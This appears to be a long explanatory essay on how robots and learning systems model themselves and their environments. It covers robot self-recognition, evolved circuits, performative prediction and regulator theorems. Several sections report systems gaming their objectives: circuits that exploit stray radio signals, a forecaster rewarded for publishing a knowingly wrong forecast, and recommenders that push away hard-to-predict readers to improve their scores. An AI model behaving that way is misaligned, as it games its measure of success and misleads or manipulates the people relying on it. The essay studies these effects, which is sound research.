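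In four further scenes, the researchers added a mirror and asked the agent to find both its body and the body's reflection. The method did well, with precision between 0.71 and 0.99, but it does not distinguish a body from its reflection, because it tests only whether something changes when the agent sends a signal, and both do. Chimpanzees pass the classic mirror test by using their reflection to find a mark on their own face, which requires them to recognize the face in the mirror as an image of their own. The agent's criterion would also count its shadow, or a stick it always holds, as part of its body. The designer must still decide where the agent's body ends and its effects on its surroundings begin.

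Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, study self-recognition in a real humanoid robot with 29 joints. An outside camera films the robot together with a person. The program receives the robot's joint readings and the outlines of both bodies, without a label showing which outline is the robot's. It learns this from timing, because the current joint readings should match one of the outlines in the current picture but probably none in a picture from another moment. By training to recognise pictures from the same moment as the joint readings, the network also learns which outline to attend to.

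The program picked the correct body in 99.7 per cent of test frames. It could have done this just by learning what a robot looks like, so the researchers also tested it on a simulated scene with two identical humanoids, where it scored 99.5 per cent. Two general-purpose AI models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, received the same scenes and joint angles and scored between 43 and 63 per cent, where guessing would score about 50.

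The researchers then trained a three-dimensional model of the body on the selected outlines, and it was as accurate as one trained on perfect outlines. When they deliberately replaced a tenth of the outlines with those of the other body, a faint second body began to appear in the robot's model, and when they replaced half, the model failed. Using the model trained without these swaps, the real robot brought its hand close enough to switch on a lamp in 44 of 50 attempts. When it had to reach the lamp through a hole in a board, it succeeded in 10 of 14 attempts.

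### What the designers supplied

Evarts writes that the Columbia arm began with "zero prior knowledge of physics, geometry, or motor dynamics". Claims like this are common in the field, but they cover only part of what a robot needs to know about itself, and in every experiment the designers provided some of what the robot needed.

| Experiment | Where the observations came from | What the designers supplied |
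|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot (2006) | Tilt sensors in the robot | The number of limbs and, after the damage, the assumption that only their sizes had changed |
| Columbia arm, as described by Evarts | Recorded movements of the arm | The choice of what to predict |
| Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues | Five depth cameras outside the robot | Camera positions, joint readings and two possible kinds of damage |
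| Hu and colleagues | One camera outside the robot | Camera position, joint readings and the first two joint axes |
| Chen and Tan | Outside cameras and measured positions of the end of the arm | Camera positions, joint readings and how the joints connect |
| Sun and colleagues | A simulator's list of objects | The number of signals and the features of each object |
| Chen, Gao and colleagues | One camera outside the robot | Candidate outlines and joint readings grouped by torso and limbs |

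Joint readings provide more information about the body than they may seem to. A network that takes four joint angles as input has the number of joints built in, and it does not have to learn that these numbers describe joints rather than, say, temperatures. Sun and colleagues' agent has no joint readings, but it is still given which signals are its own and how many there are.

An outside camera gives a robot an engineer's view of its body, but the robot must also assume that the camera stays in place. If somebody nudged the camera in Hu and colleagues' experiment, every picture would shift, and retraining could produce a model of an arm that leans to one side. Some systems need less outside help. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) describes a robot with 12 joints that learned to predict its own movement from a single first-person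 camera. MIT EECS's *Robot, know thyself* presents a method that needs several cameras during training but only one afterwards. The method learns how each visible point moves in response to a command, so it also works for soft robots, which have no rigid links to measure.

### The computer that runs the model

All these systems model the robot's geometry or movement, but none represents the computer it runs on. Hu and colleagues' network takes up 333 kilobytes, and no part of it represents the memory that stores it or the processor that runs it. According to Evarts, Kwiatkowski and Lipson were exploring in 2019 whether robots could model "their own minds" as well as their bodies, but the later systems described here model only bodies.

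Suppose a memory fault changed some of the numbers in the network that Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained. Its predictions would no longer match the scans, so the damage program would report a change. If the inferred joint angles still matched the commands, the program would wrongly report that the arm had a new shape. Retraining on new scans might still fix the network, because it would replace the corrupted numbers, but it could not repair a fault in the retraining program.

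An engineer can reply that controlling a robot requires no more than a model of its body. In an article from Columbia Engineering, Lipson says an accurate self-model is valuable because a robot that has one functions better and makes better decisions. To touch a lamp, a robot needs to know where its hand will be for each set of joint angles. That relationship doesn't depend on what the processor is doing, so long as the processor works. Adding the state of the memory chips to the model would slow planning without changing the path of the hand. The body model doesn't have to be perfect, either. When Chen and Tan's real arm corrected itself using a camera's measurements of a marker, its median error fell from 6.2 to 4.3 mm. Whether good control requires any model at all is a separate question.

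The reply holds for the reaching tasks in these experiments, where the target and any obstacle stayed still while the robot planned. It is less convincing when the time spent computing affects the result. The planner built by Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues took 7.4 seconds on average to find a path around the block. If the block had been moving, the path might have been out of date before the arm set off, so a good planner would have had to allow for its own delay. An engineer could measure the delay and add it to the program as a constant. The robot would have to learn about its own computer only if the delay changed in ways the engineer had not foreseen, for example because the processor slowed as it got hot.

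## Circuits and forecasts with effects outside the listed actions

The designer of a POMDP lists the possible actions, A, and observations, Ω, in advance. A robot's processor may heat up and slow down, which affects the robot in a way that no command in its action set describes. Two experiments with evolved electronic circuits show how such lists can be incomplete. Forecasters can have the same problem, because a published forecast may change the event it predicts even if nobody has listed publication as an action.

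### A circuit that needed its unconnected cells

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a genetic algorithm to configure a chip whose cells can be rewired by loading a string of bits. The circuit occupied a 10 by 10 corner of the chip, and 1,800 bits in total set what its cells computed and how they connected to their neighbours. It had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but the circuit had none, and each cell responded within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeated.

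The algorithm started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one into the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order and measured the output. A string scored well if the circuit's average output voltage differed greatly between the two tones. High-scoring strings had more offspring, with random mutations. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit made no visible errors.

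Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed. A program chose cells at random and held their outputs at a constant 0 or 1. If the score dropped, the program released the cell; otherwise it left it fixed. The circuit needed 32 cells, some of which had no wired path to the output. Fixing one of these, in the bottom right, severely damaged the circuit's performance, even though the cell's output was not connected to anything.

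Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which. Two other tests confirmed that the circuit relied on physical details. It worked across the roughly 10 °C range of temperatures that the chip had experienced during evolution, but made errors at 23.5 °C and 43 °C. On a different part of the same chip, it scored about 7 per cent lower. A wiring diagram leaves out such details, but the algorithm scored each circuit on the chip itself, so it could favour one that worked because of them.

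### An oscillator that became a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, from ten transistors joined by programmable switches. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within one per cent of the target frequency.

Some circuits scored well without oscillating properly. On an oscilloscope, their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated. They seem to have been amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The scoring rule rewarded any strong output, even noise, because a working oscillator was very unlikely to appear by chance. The radio signals were steady enough to score well during a two-millisecond measurement.

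To pick up radio waves, a circuit needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The metal tracks on the circuit board provided the aerial, and an open switch provided the input. The researchers found further evidence of such an input when they brought a hand close to the board. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose and stayed high while the hand was there, unless the person was electrically grounded.

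In POMDP terms, the radio signal was an observation missing from Ω. Some other circuits used the oscilloscope as a path to ground and failed when someone unplugged it. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

### A forecast that changes the event

Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability p that a petrol station will run dry before Sunday. Drivers who read a high forecast fill up early, so the probability that the station runs dry becomes

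$$f(p)=0.2+0.6p$$

The forecaster does not know this formula. It publishes the same forecast every week for a year, then uses the share of weeks in which the station ran dry as its forecast for the following year. Its first forecast is 0.2. For simplicity, we assume that each year's share equals the true probability.

| Year | Published forecast | Resulting probability | Forecast's distance from 0.5 |
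|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.320 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.392 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.392 | 0.435 | 0.108 |
| 4 | 0.435 | 0.461 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 0.497 | 0.498 | 0.003 |

A forecast is correct if it equals the probability that results from publishing it, so that p = 0.2 + 0.6p. The only solution is 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from both sides of the formula gives

$$f(p)-0.5=0.6\,(p-0.5)$$

Each year therefore leaves 60 per cent of the previous year's error, and the forecasts approach 0.5 from any starting point.

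In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions *performative* when they influence the outcome they predict. Their general version replaces the forecast with a predictive model and the yearly correction with retraining on new data. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data that result from its use would leave it unchanged. They prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the measure of error is well behaved and the data do not respond too strongly to changes in the model. The petrol example meets the second condition for squared error, because its response is 0.6 and must be below 1.

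They also tested retraining on a credit-scoring problem, using real records of 18,357 people. Simulated applicants changed three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less likely to default. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly, but did not when they responded strongly. The researchers had to assume how applicants would respond.

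A stable forecast need not have the smallest error. If the outcome is 1 when the station runs dry and 0 otherwise, the expected squared error of a petrol forecast p is 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p). This is largest, at 0.25, for the stable and correct forecast of 0.5. Forecasts of 0 and 1 each have an expected squared error of only 0.2, although the true probabilities they produce are 0.2 and 0.8. Their error is smaller because they make the outcome less uncertain. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes the same effect in a related example, where methods that look for stable models converge on the one with the largest error.

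A forecaster rewarded for low squared error would therefore have a reason to publish a wrong forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that the usual scoring rules cannot in general reward correct forecasts when the forecasts affect outcomes. One remedy it proposes is to score an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probability that results from publishing it. In the petrol example, this gap is zero only when the forecast is 0.5.

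### An event with no correct forecast

Now suppose that the station runs dry only if the forecast is below one half, because at one half or above the owner orders an extra delivery. If the forecaster publishes 0.2, the station is certain to run dry, but correcting the forecast to 1 ensures that it won't. If the forecaster keeps correcting each year, the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 for ever, as Perdomo and colleagues note of an equivalent example. No definite forecast is correct, though a randomised one may be.

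The trouble comes from the jump at one half. If the probability changed continuously with the forecast, it would equal the forecast at some point between 0 and 1. But correcting the forecast each year might not lead to that point. If the probability were 1 − p for a forecast of p, a forecast of 0.5 would be correct, but a forecaster who started at 0.2 would alternate between 0.2 and 0.8.

Boeken and colleagues show that a forecaster can sometimes avoid the problem by making a conditional forecast. In their example, policymakers impose social distancing if they expect many Covid-19 cases, and distancing then prevents the cases. Any single forecast is wrong, but it is correct to forecast many cases without distancing and few with it. The petrol forecaster could likewise publish one forecast for a week with an extra delivery and another for a week without one. This works if the forecast affects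 the station only through the owner's decision. If drivers also react to the forecast, the condition must include their behaviour.

### Learners that change their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study algorithms that can improve their scores by changing the data they receive. A news recommender that predicts clicks can improve its score by learning its readers' interests or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. They call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs *auto-induced distributional shift*. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a collision warning makes drivers avoid the crash it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) makes the same point about predictions of disease that allow doctors to prevent it.

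The researchers wanted to know when a learner would exploit a shift that its designers meant it to ignore. One of their tests is a small POMDP in which the hidden state is the learner's previous action and the learner observes nothing. If it cooperates, it loses half a point immediately and gains one point in the next round. The training method counted only the immediate reward, so the learner should have chosen the other action, defecting.

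With ordinary training, the learner almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. A learner that had cooperated in the previous round scored higher in the present one, so the selection step favoured cooperators even though each learner's own training ignored the future.

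Cooperation also arose without selection. In three of five runs, a single learner trained with Q-learning, a standard method, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time, again with only immediate rewards. Because it usually repeated its last action, it mostly cooperated in rounds when it also received the point for having cooperated in the round before. It could not observe its previous action, so it credited the point to its current one.

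In a simulated news service, showing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and changed the mix of readers faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of reader. The researchers built these shifts into the simulation, so the experiment shows that the choice of training method can amplify them, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real services.

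A remedy called *context swapping* moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its actions. This greatly reduced cooperation in the small tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

### Adding the missing action

A defender of the POMDP can reply that the designer only has to enlarge the action set. If publishing a forecast affects the petrol station, "publish p" belongs in A, and the transition function should depend on p. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes all of performative prediction as a special case of a Markov decision process whose actions are the models one could deploy. Designers who know the response to a model well enough to simulate it can retrain the model against the simulation as often as they like before deploying it.

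The larger action set even helps with the event that has no correct forecast, because it lets the forecaster publish something other than what it believes. The forecaster can publish 0.5, which has the smallest squared error available, while correctly believing that the station will not run dry, though readers of the forecast would still be misinformed.

If the forecaster knows that its forecasts may affect the outcome but not how much, the designer can make the strength of the effect a hidden variable. Once the forecaster has settled on 0.5, the station runs dry half the time, as it would if the probability were 0.5 regardless of the forecast. More years at 0.5 cannot distinguish these two hypotheses. To learn the strength of the effect, the forecaster has to publish a different number, which it expects to be less accurate under at least one of them. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues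 (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, likewise find a general trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

The forecaster's early records do not settle the question either. The share of dry weeks rose from 0.32 to 0.392 and then 0.435, but a growing town could have caused the same rise. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025) models both kinds of change in the data, those caused by the learner's actions and those caused by outside influences.

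Random assignment can separate them. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions of 0 and 1 at random and comparing the outcomes. If the event has probability α₀ after a prediction of 0 and α₁ after a prediction of 1, and m is the average of these two probabilities, their estimate of the minimum number of cases needed in each group is equivalent to

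$$N=3.841\times\frac{2m(1-m)}{(\alpha_1-\alpha_0)^2}$$

The constant 3.841 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent. For the petrol station, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the formula gives about six weeks per group. For probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51, it gives about 19,200. Even with that many, the test would miss the effect about half the time, because the expected difference only just reaches the threshold. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too weak to detect with the cases available. Collecting more cases may be expensive or, where a prediction decides a patient's treatment, unethical.

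This experiment works because somebody already suspects that the prediction affects the outcome and records both. Thompson's search needed no theory of how the cells might interact, but it tested only cells, so it could not have found a dependence on a soldering iron.

Bird and Layzell's simulations could include only the channels that somebody had already found. When they represented the oscilloscope as a resistor, the simulated circuit worked, which confirmed the oscilloscope's role. Their simulations of the successful oscillators did not oscillate, even with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuits. They argue that a simulated agent cannot acquire a truly new sensor, because the experimenter has to specify in advance everything that can affect it.

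Designers can also try to block unlisted channels. Digital engineers keep transistors fully on or off and usually coordinate them with a clock, so small electrical disturbances do not change the result. The petrol forecaster could seal its forecast until Sunday. This would stop drivers and the owner from reacting to the forecast, but would also make it useless to them.

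## A thermostat and a three-state controller: what internal states are a model of

The robots that learned the shape of their bodies kept their self-models in neural networks that researchers had built for the purpose. A thermostat has no such network, yet it keeps a room at a comfortable temperature. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed in the title of a 1970 paper that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps some quantity within limits, so the claim would cover thermostats too.

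Conant and Ashby's theorem proves less than its title claims. It concerns regulators that respond to the state of a system and try to make the outcome as predictable as possible. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem needs several strong assumptions and shows only that such a regulator has a deterministic policy, meaning that it always responds to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby treat this policy as a model because it assigns a response to each state, but a regulator that gives the same response to every state also has such a policy. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) adds that the theorem covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex".

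There are also apparent counterexamples, such as the small vehicles Valentino Braitenberg described, whose light sensors connect directly to their motors. Such a vehicle can steer towards a lamp although it contains nothing that looks like a map.

### Beliefs that an observer ascribes

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all these cases by changing what counts as a model. Conant and Ashby call a regulator a model if it behaves like a simplified version of the system, whereas Virgo and colleagues say an agent has a model if an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment.

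They describe the agent and its environment as two coupled machines. The agent has a set X of internal states. In state x it takes the action r(x), and after a sensor reading s it moves to the state u(x, s). The environment has a set Y of states and a function e, which turns a state and an action into a new state and a sensor reading. One step of the coupled system is

$$(y',s)=e(y,r(x)),\qquad x'=u(x,s)$$

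There is no randomness, and time moves in whole steps.

The observer then chooses a *good set* G, which contains the pairs (x, y) that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if G has a nonempty subset R, called a *regulating set*, such that a system in R at one step is still in R at the next. A system that starts in R therefore succeeds at every step.

From R the observer can read off beliefs. An agent in state x "believes" that the environment is in one of the states

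$$\psi(x)=\{y:(x,y)\in R\}$$

A belief of this kind is a list of possibilities without probabilities. The beliefs are consistent if, after each reading, the new belief includes every possibility that a careful reasoner starting from the old belief could not rule out. It may include more, which amounts to forgetting.

Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator, for a given G and R, exactly when these beliefs are consistent, at least one internal state has a non-empty belief, and every possibility in every belief counts as success. The proof is short because "the system stays in R" and "the beliefs stay consistent" are the same condition in different notation.

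### The thermostat

Virgo and colleagues mention a thermostat whose good set is every room temperature from 19 to 25 °C. The rest of this example is invented. The thermostat has two states, heating and resting. Each minute the room warms by one degree if the thermostat is heating and cools by one degree if it is resting. A sensor then reports "cold" at 20 °C or below, "hot" at 24 °C or above, and "medium" in between. After "cold" the thermostat heats, after "hot" it rests, and after "medium" it stays in its current state.

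Two of the pairs in the good set lead straight out of it. If the thermostat is heating at 25 °C, the room reaches 26 °C, and if it is resting at 19 °C, the room falls to 18 °C. The other pairs lead only to one another, so they form a regulating set. An observer can therefore ascribe to the heating thermostat the belief that the room is between 19 and 24 °C, and to the resting thermostat the belief that it is between 20 and 25 °C.

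| State and belief | Next report | What a careful reasoner would conclude | Next state and belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating, 19–24 °C | Cold | 20 °C | Heating, 19–24 °C |
| Heating, 19–24 °C | Medium | 21–23 °C | Heating, 19–24 °C |
| Heating, 19–24 °C | Hot | 24–25 °C | Resting, 20–25 °C |
| Resting, 20–25 °C | Cold | 19–20 °C | Heating, 19–24 °C |
| Resting, 20–25 °C | Medium | 21–23 °C | Resting, 20–25 °C |
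| Resting, 20–25 °C | Hot | 24 °C | Resting, 20–25 °C |

In every row, the new belief includes everything in the careful reasoner's conclusion, so the beliefs are consistent. The top row also shows the forgetting, since the reasoner knows that the room is at exactly 20 °C but a two-state thermostat cannot store that information.

### How much of a model this is

Under the theorem, every good regulator has a model, but the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop. It has only one internal state, so an observer can ascribe only one unchanging belief to it, and describing it this way teaches us little. They put a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, at the other extreme. The thermostat is much closer to the doorstop, since its beliefs only alternate between two overlapping ranges. Many of the simple robots that seemed to refute Conant and Ashby fall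 somewhere between the doorstop and the detective, because they rely on their surroundings to do part of the work. For the same reason, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always start by building a model.

The model also depends partly on the observer, who chooses where the agent ends, what counts as success and which regulating set to use. The thermostat also has a smaller regulating set, in which the room is between 20 and 23 °C during heating and between 21 and 24 °C during resting. With this set, the same device has narrower beliefs and considers a report of "cold" during heating impossible. But the observer cannot ascribe just any beliefs. If we narrow the heating belief further, to 21–23 °C, the reading fails the test, because a thermostat resting at 21 °C lets the room fall to 20 °C, receives the report "cold" and starts heating with a belief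 that excludes the true temperature.

Finally, the model is of the environment even if the agent regulates only itself. Suppose the thermostat melts if its sensor ever registers 26 °C or more, and the observer counts it as successful as long as it has not melted, however cold the room gets. The good set now depends only on the thermostat's own condition. Yet under the largest regulating set, the heating thermostat believes that the room is at 24 °C or below, and the resting thermostat believes that the room is at 26 °C or below. Both beliefs are about the room, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a self-model in a system that keeps itself in working order. An observer can bring some of the hardware into the beliefs by moving the boundary, for example by counting the heater as part of the environment, but the agent's beliefs are never about the parts that remain inside it.

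The theorem applies only to systems without randomness, and Virgo and colleagues do not think it is obvious how to extend it to random ones. The rover's unreliable camera, for example, would need a different treatment.

### Reading a machine as the solver of a POMDP

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, had already proposed a stricter test that uses probabilities. It asks whether an observer can read a physical system as an agent with beliefs and a goal. The system must have internal states, inputs and outputs, as a digital computer does. The observer proposes a POMDP and a map ψ, which assigns to each internal state m a probability distribution over the POMDP's hidden states. The reading must satisfy two conditions:

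- *Updating:* whenever an input moves the system from state m to state m′, ψ(m′) is the belief that Bayes' rule gives for someone who started with ψ(m), took the system's action and observed that input.
- *Acting:* in every state m, the system's output is the best action for the belief ψ(m).

Their example is a machine whose internal state is a number m between 0 and 1. Its output is 1 if m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. If m is 0.1188 or more and the input is 1, the next state is

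$$m'=\frac{9}{5}-\frac{72}{5m+60}$$

This update takes the machine's m from 0.5 to 0.648, and nothing in the formula refers to beliefs. In 1978, Edward Sondik solved a POMDP with two hidden states. If an agent in that problem gives hidden state 1 a probability of 0.5, takes action 2 and observes 1, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 0.648. The best action changes from 1 to 2 when the probability reaches 0.1188. An observer can therefore read m as the machine's probability for hidden state 1.

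The machine need not be in a situation like the one Sondik described. Biehl and Virgo test only whether the beliefs are consistent, and consistent beliefs can be false. For example, after radiation corrupted the rover's stored belief, each later update would still follow correctly from the previous number, so the test could not detect the damage. The test also excludes any system that only approximates Bayes' rule, including many practical robots.

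### Agents that can pursue many goals

An observer can attribute a model to a thermostat because it succeeds at one task, but that model may be trivial. Richens and colleagues conclude that if an agent succeeds at a great many tasks, its policy must contain an accurate model of the environment, which someone who knows only the policy could extract.

In their setting, the agent fully observes an environment with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. Every state is reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the length of its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

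The extraction works like a series of bets. Suppose we want to know the probability p that a certain action in state s leads to state s′. We give the agent a goal that it can reach in two ways. It can press a left-hand button and then try the action N times, with at most k of the attempts leading to s′. Or it can press a right-hand button and make the same N attempts, with more than k of them leading to s′. A competent agent presses the button for the likelier result. If k is small it presses the right-hand button, and as we raise k it switches to the left-hand one near k = pN. The switching point thus gives an estimate of p. Richens and colleagues prove that their estimate is off by at most

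$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

This limit is about 0.065 when p = 0.7, the agent always does as well as possible (δ = 0), and the goals have depth 101. The model becomes more accurate as the agent masters deeper goals.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the average error was still small and shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

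Richens and colleagues prove that the result does not extend to agents that care only about the next step, because such an agent's policy need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. For general agents, they show that the policy contains this information but leave open whether the agent uses it to plan.

The extracted model includes only those parts of the agent's own hardware that the designer put in the state. Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot has its battery level as its state, so a more general robot of this kind would have to model how often searching drains the battery. It would not need to model faults in its processor, because they are not in the state.

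Assuming that the agent sees the full state is a serious limitation for a robot with hidden faults. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and also allows the agent to act at random, provided that δ is below one half. But the goals still refer to the hidden states. In the most extreme case, where every state produces the same observation, the agent does best to choose one of the two buttons and then act at random, and it may reach the goal without ever finding out. Its choice of button still reveals p, but it could not have learned p from observations that never vary, so somebody would have had to build that knowledge in.

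Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the hidden world. He leaves open which transition probabilities one could still recover. So there is not yet a theorem about which hidden facts about its own motors a robot must know to succeed at tasks whose results it can see.

### Disputed boundaries

All these results assume that somebody has already drawn a boundary between agent and environment. Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system counts as an agent depends on such choices. They examine four properties of agents and argue that judging whether a system has any of them requires an arbitrary commitment. Where to draw the boundary is one such commitment, but their argument does not rest on boundaries alone. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects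 that agency would then be a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. Virgo and colleagues take a position between the two: the observer chooses a reading, but the patterns that make it possible are real. The thermostat supports their position, because an observer can choose between the wider and narrower pairs of temperature ranges but cannot make the failed reading work by preferring it.

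Supporters of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle define the boundary statistically. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates a system's inside from its outside, so that once the blanket's state is known, the outside gives no further information about the inside, or the reverse. On this theory, the internal states of a system with a blanket encode beliefs about the world beyond it. Critics dispute that a blanket marks a real boundary, because which blankets a system has depends on the variables a modeller includes. Biehl and Virgo object that the original theory derives the system's model from the actual dynamics outside, so the model cannot differ from the environment. The theory therefore cannot describe a robot that wrongly assumes its motor is sound. Virgo and colleagues developed their theorem partly in an attempt to avoid some of the theory's approximations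 and technical assumptions, but they do not know whether the theorem and the theory are precisely related.

### Three kinds of world model

In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things that a system's internal states could model, if they form a model.

| Model | Takes as given | Predicts |
|---|---|---|
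| Environment model | Any sequence of future actions | Future observations |
| Agent model | Any sequence of future observations | Future actions |
| Joint model | Only the history so far | Future actions and observations together |

They build all three the way Rosas and colleagues built the ε-transducer, treating two histories as the same state if they lead to the same predictions. The three models predict different things, so they can group the same histories differently. An agent needs an environment model to compare actions it might take. A joint model describes what actually happens when a particular agent interacts with a particular environment, and some Bayesian agents use one to predict their own actions.

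We can picture the environment in Baltieri and colleagues' example as a coin under a cup. The agent has two actions. *Reset* shakes the cup, so the coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, and *hold* leaves the coin as it is. After each action, a sensor reports heads or tails. Baltieri and colleagues let the sensor be wrong with any fixed probability between 0 and one half, and we use 0.1.

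The agent is a controller with three memory states, α, β and γ. In α it resets and moves to β. In β it holds, then moves to γ if the sensor reports heads and back to α if it reports tails. In γ it holds once more and returns to α. The controller therefore never holds more than twice in a row.

The agent model has three states, one for each memory state. Anyone who knows the memory state can predict the controller's actions for any sequence of sensor reports, and no two memory states give the same predictions.

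The environment model has infinitely many. After a reset and a report of heads, the coin shows heads with probability 0.9. Each further hold with a report of heads multiplies the odds by nine, which raises the probability to 0.988, then to 0.9986, and so on without ever reaching 1. If p is the current probability of heads, the probability that the sensor reports heads after another hold is

$$0.1+0.8p$$

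For the three values of p above, this gives 0.820, 0.890 and 0.899. The differences shrink but never disappear, so every additional report of heads creates a new state. An environment model must include all these states because it has to allow for any sequence of actions, including a thousand holds in a row.

The joint model needs only five states, since the controller resets the coin before more evidence can accumulate.

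| Controller's memory | Probability that the coin shows heads | Next action | Probability of a heads report | Memory after heads / tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | Makes no difference | Reset | 0.50 | β / β |
| β | 0.9 | Hold | 0.82 | γ / α |
| β | 0.1 | Hold | 0.18 | γ / α |
| γ | 0.988 | Hold | 0.89 | α / α |
| γ | 0.5 | Hold | 0.50 | α / α |

The probability of heads doesn't matter in α because the next action shakes the cup. In β it is 0.9 if the sensor reported heads after the reset and 0.1 if it reported tails. If the sensor then reports heads after the hold, these probabilities rise to 0.988 and 0.5, which gives the two states with memory γ.

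Baltieri and colleagues also define an environment model restricted to the actions the controller actually takes. Like any environment model, it receives actions as inputs. If the controller would take the given action at that point, the model predicts the observation as usual. If the controller would never take it, the model outputs a failure symbol and enters a *sink*, a state it never leaves and in which it outputs only that symbol. In the example, the five joint states remain distinct, and the sink is a sixth state. A hold in α, or a reset in β or γ, leads to the sink.

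They prove that the joint model always determines this restricted environment model completely, but it does not in general determine the unrestricted one. They therefore warn anyone who examines trained AI systems that if a network learns a compact internal state from records of one policy, that state may describe the policy and environment together and give little information about how the environment would respond to a different policy.

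### Questions that conduct leaves open

Suppose a learner watches the three-state controller with no time limit and learns the exact joint model. The learner could even be part of the controller, building a self-model from its own behaviour. It can predict every action and report as well as possible, but it cannot tell what would happen if the controller held the coin a third time.

A second environment could be identical except that a third hold in a row breaks the sensor. This controller never holds three times in a row, so both environments produce the same records with the same probabilities. The learner therefore can't tell them apart however long it watches, although three holds in a row could reveal the difference.

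The records also do not show why the third hold never happens. Baltieri and colleagues note that an action may be missing because the agent cannot perform it, its policy never selects it, or an outside constraint prevents it. The action has probability zero in the joint model in all three cases. A self-model learned only from the agent's own behaviour therefore cannot distinguish actions the agent is unable to take from those it merely never takes.

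The learner could assume that a third hold works like the first two. This assumption would be right in the original environment, but it would come from the learner's prior rather than from the records.

The controller could get the evidence through occasional experiments. If it sometimes held at random when it was due to reset, runs of three or more holds would appear in the records. But runs of any length would then be possible, so the joint model would also need infinitely many states, and the controller could no longer store an exact joint model in finite memory. In the second environment, the experiment that revealed the danger would also break the sensor.

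## An agent inside a cellular automaton: the limits of self-observation

The thermostat and the three-state controller each came with a boundary already drawn between agent and environment. We can also start with a world whose definition contains no agents, only a rule that applies everywhere, and ask when part of it behaves like an agent. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) does this for a class of worlds whose best-known member is Conway's Game of Life.

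### A region of cells as an agent

Conway's Game of Life takes place on an infinite square grid of cells, each black or white. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At each tick, a black cell stays black if two or three of its neighbours are black, and a white cell turns black if exactly three are. All other cells become or stay white. All cells update at the same time, and nothing is random.

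Life has both properties that Lewandowski and colleagues require. It is *computationally universal*, meaning that with a suitable starting pattern, the grid will carry out any computation a computer can. So for any agent whose behaviour a finite program can produce, there is a pattern of cells that will behave like it. Life is also *uniformly local*, because each cell's next colour depends only on a small neighbourhood and the rule is the same everywhere.

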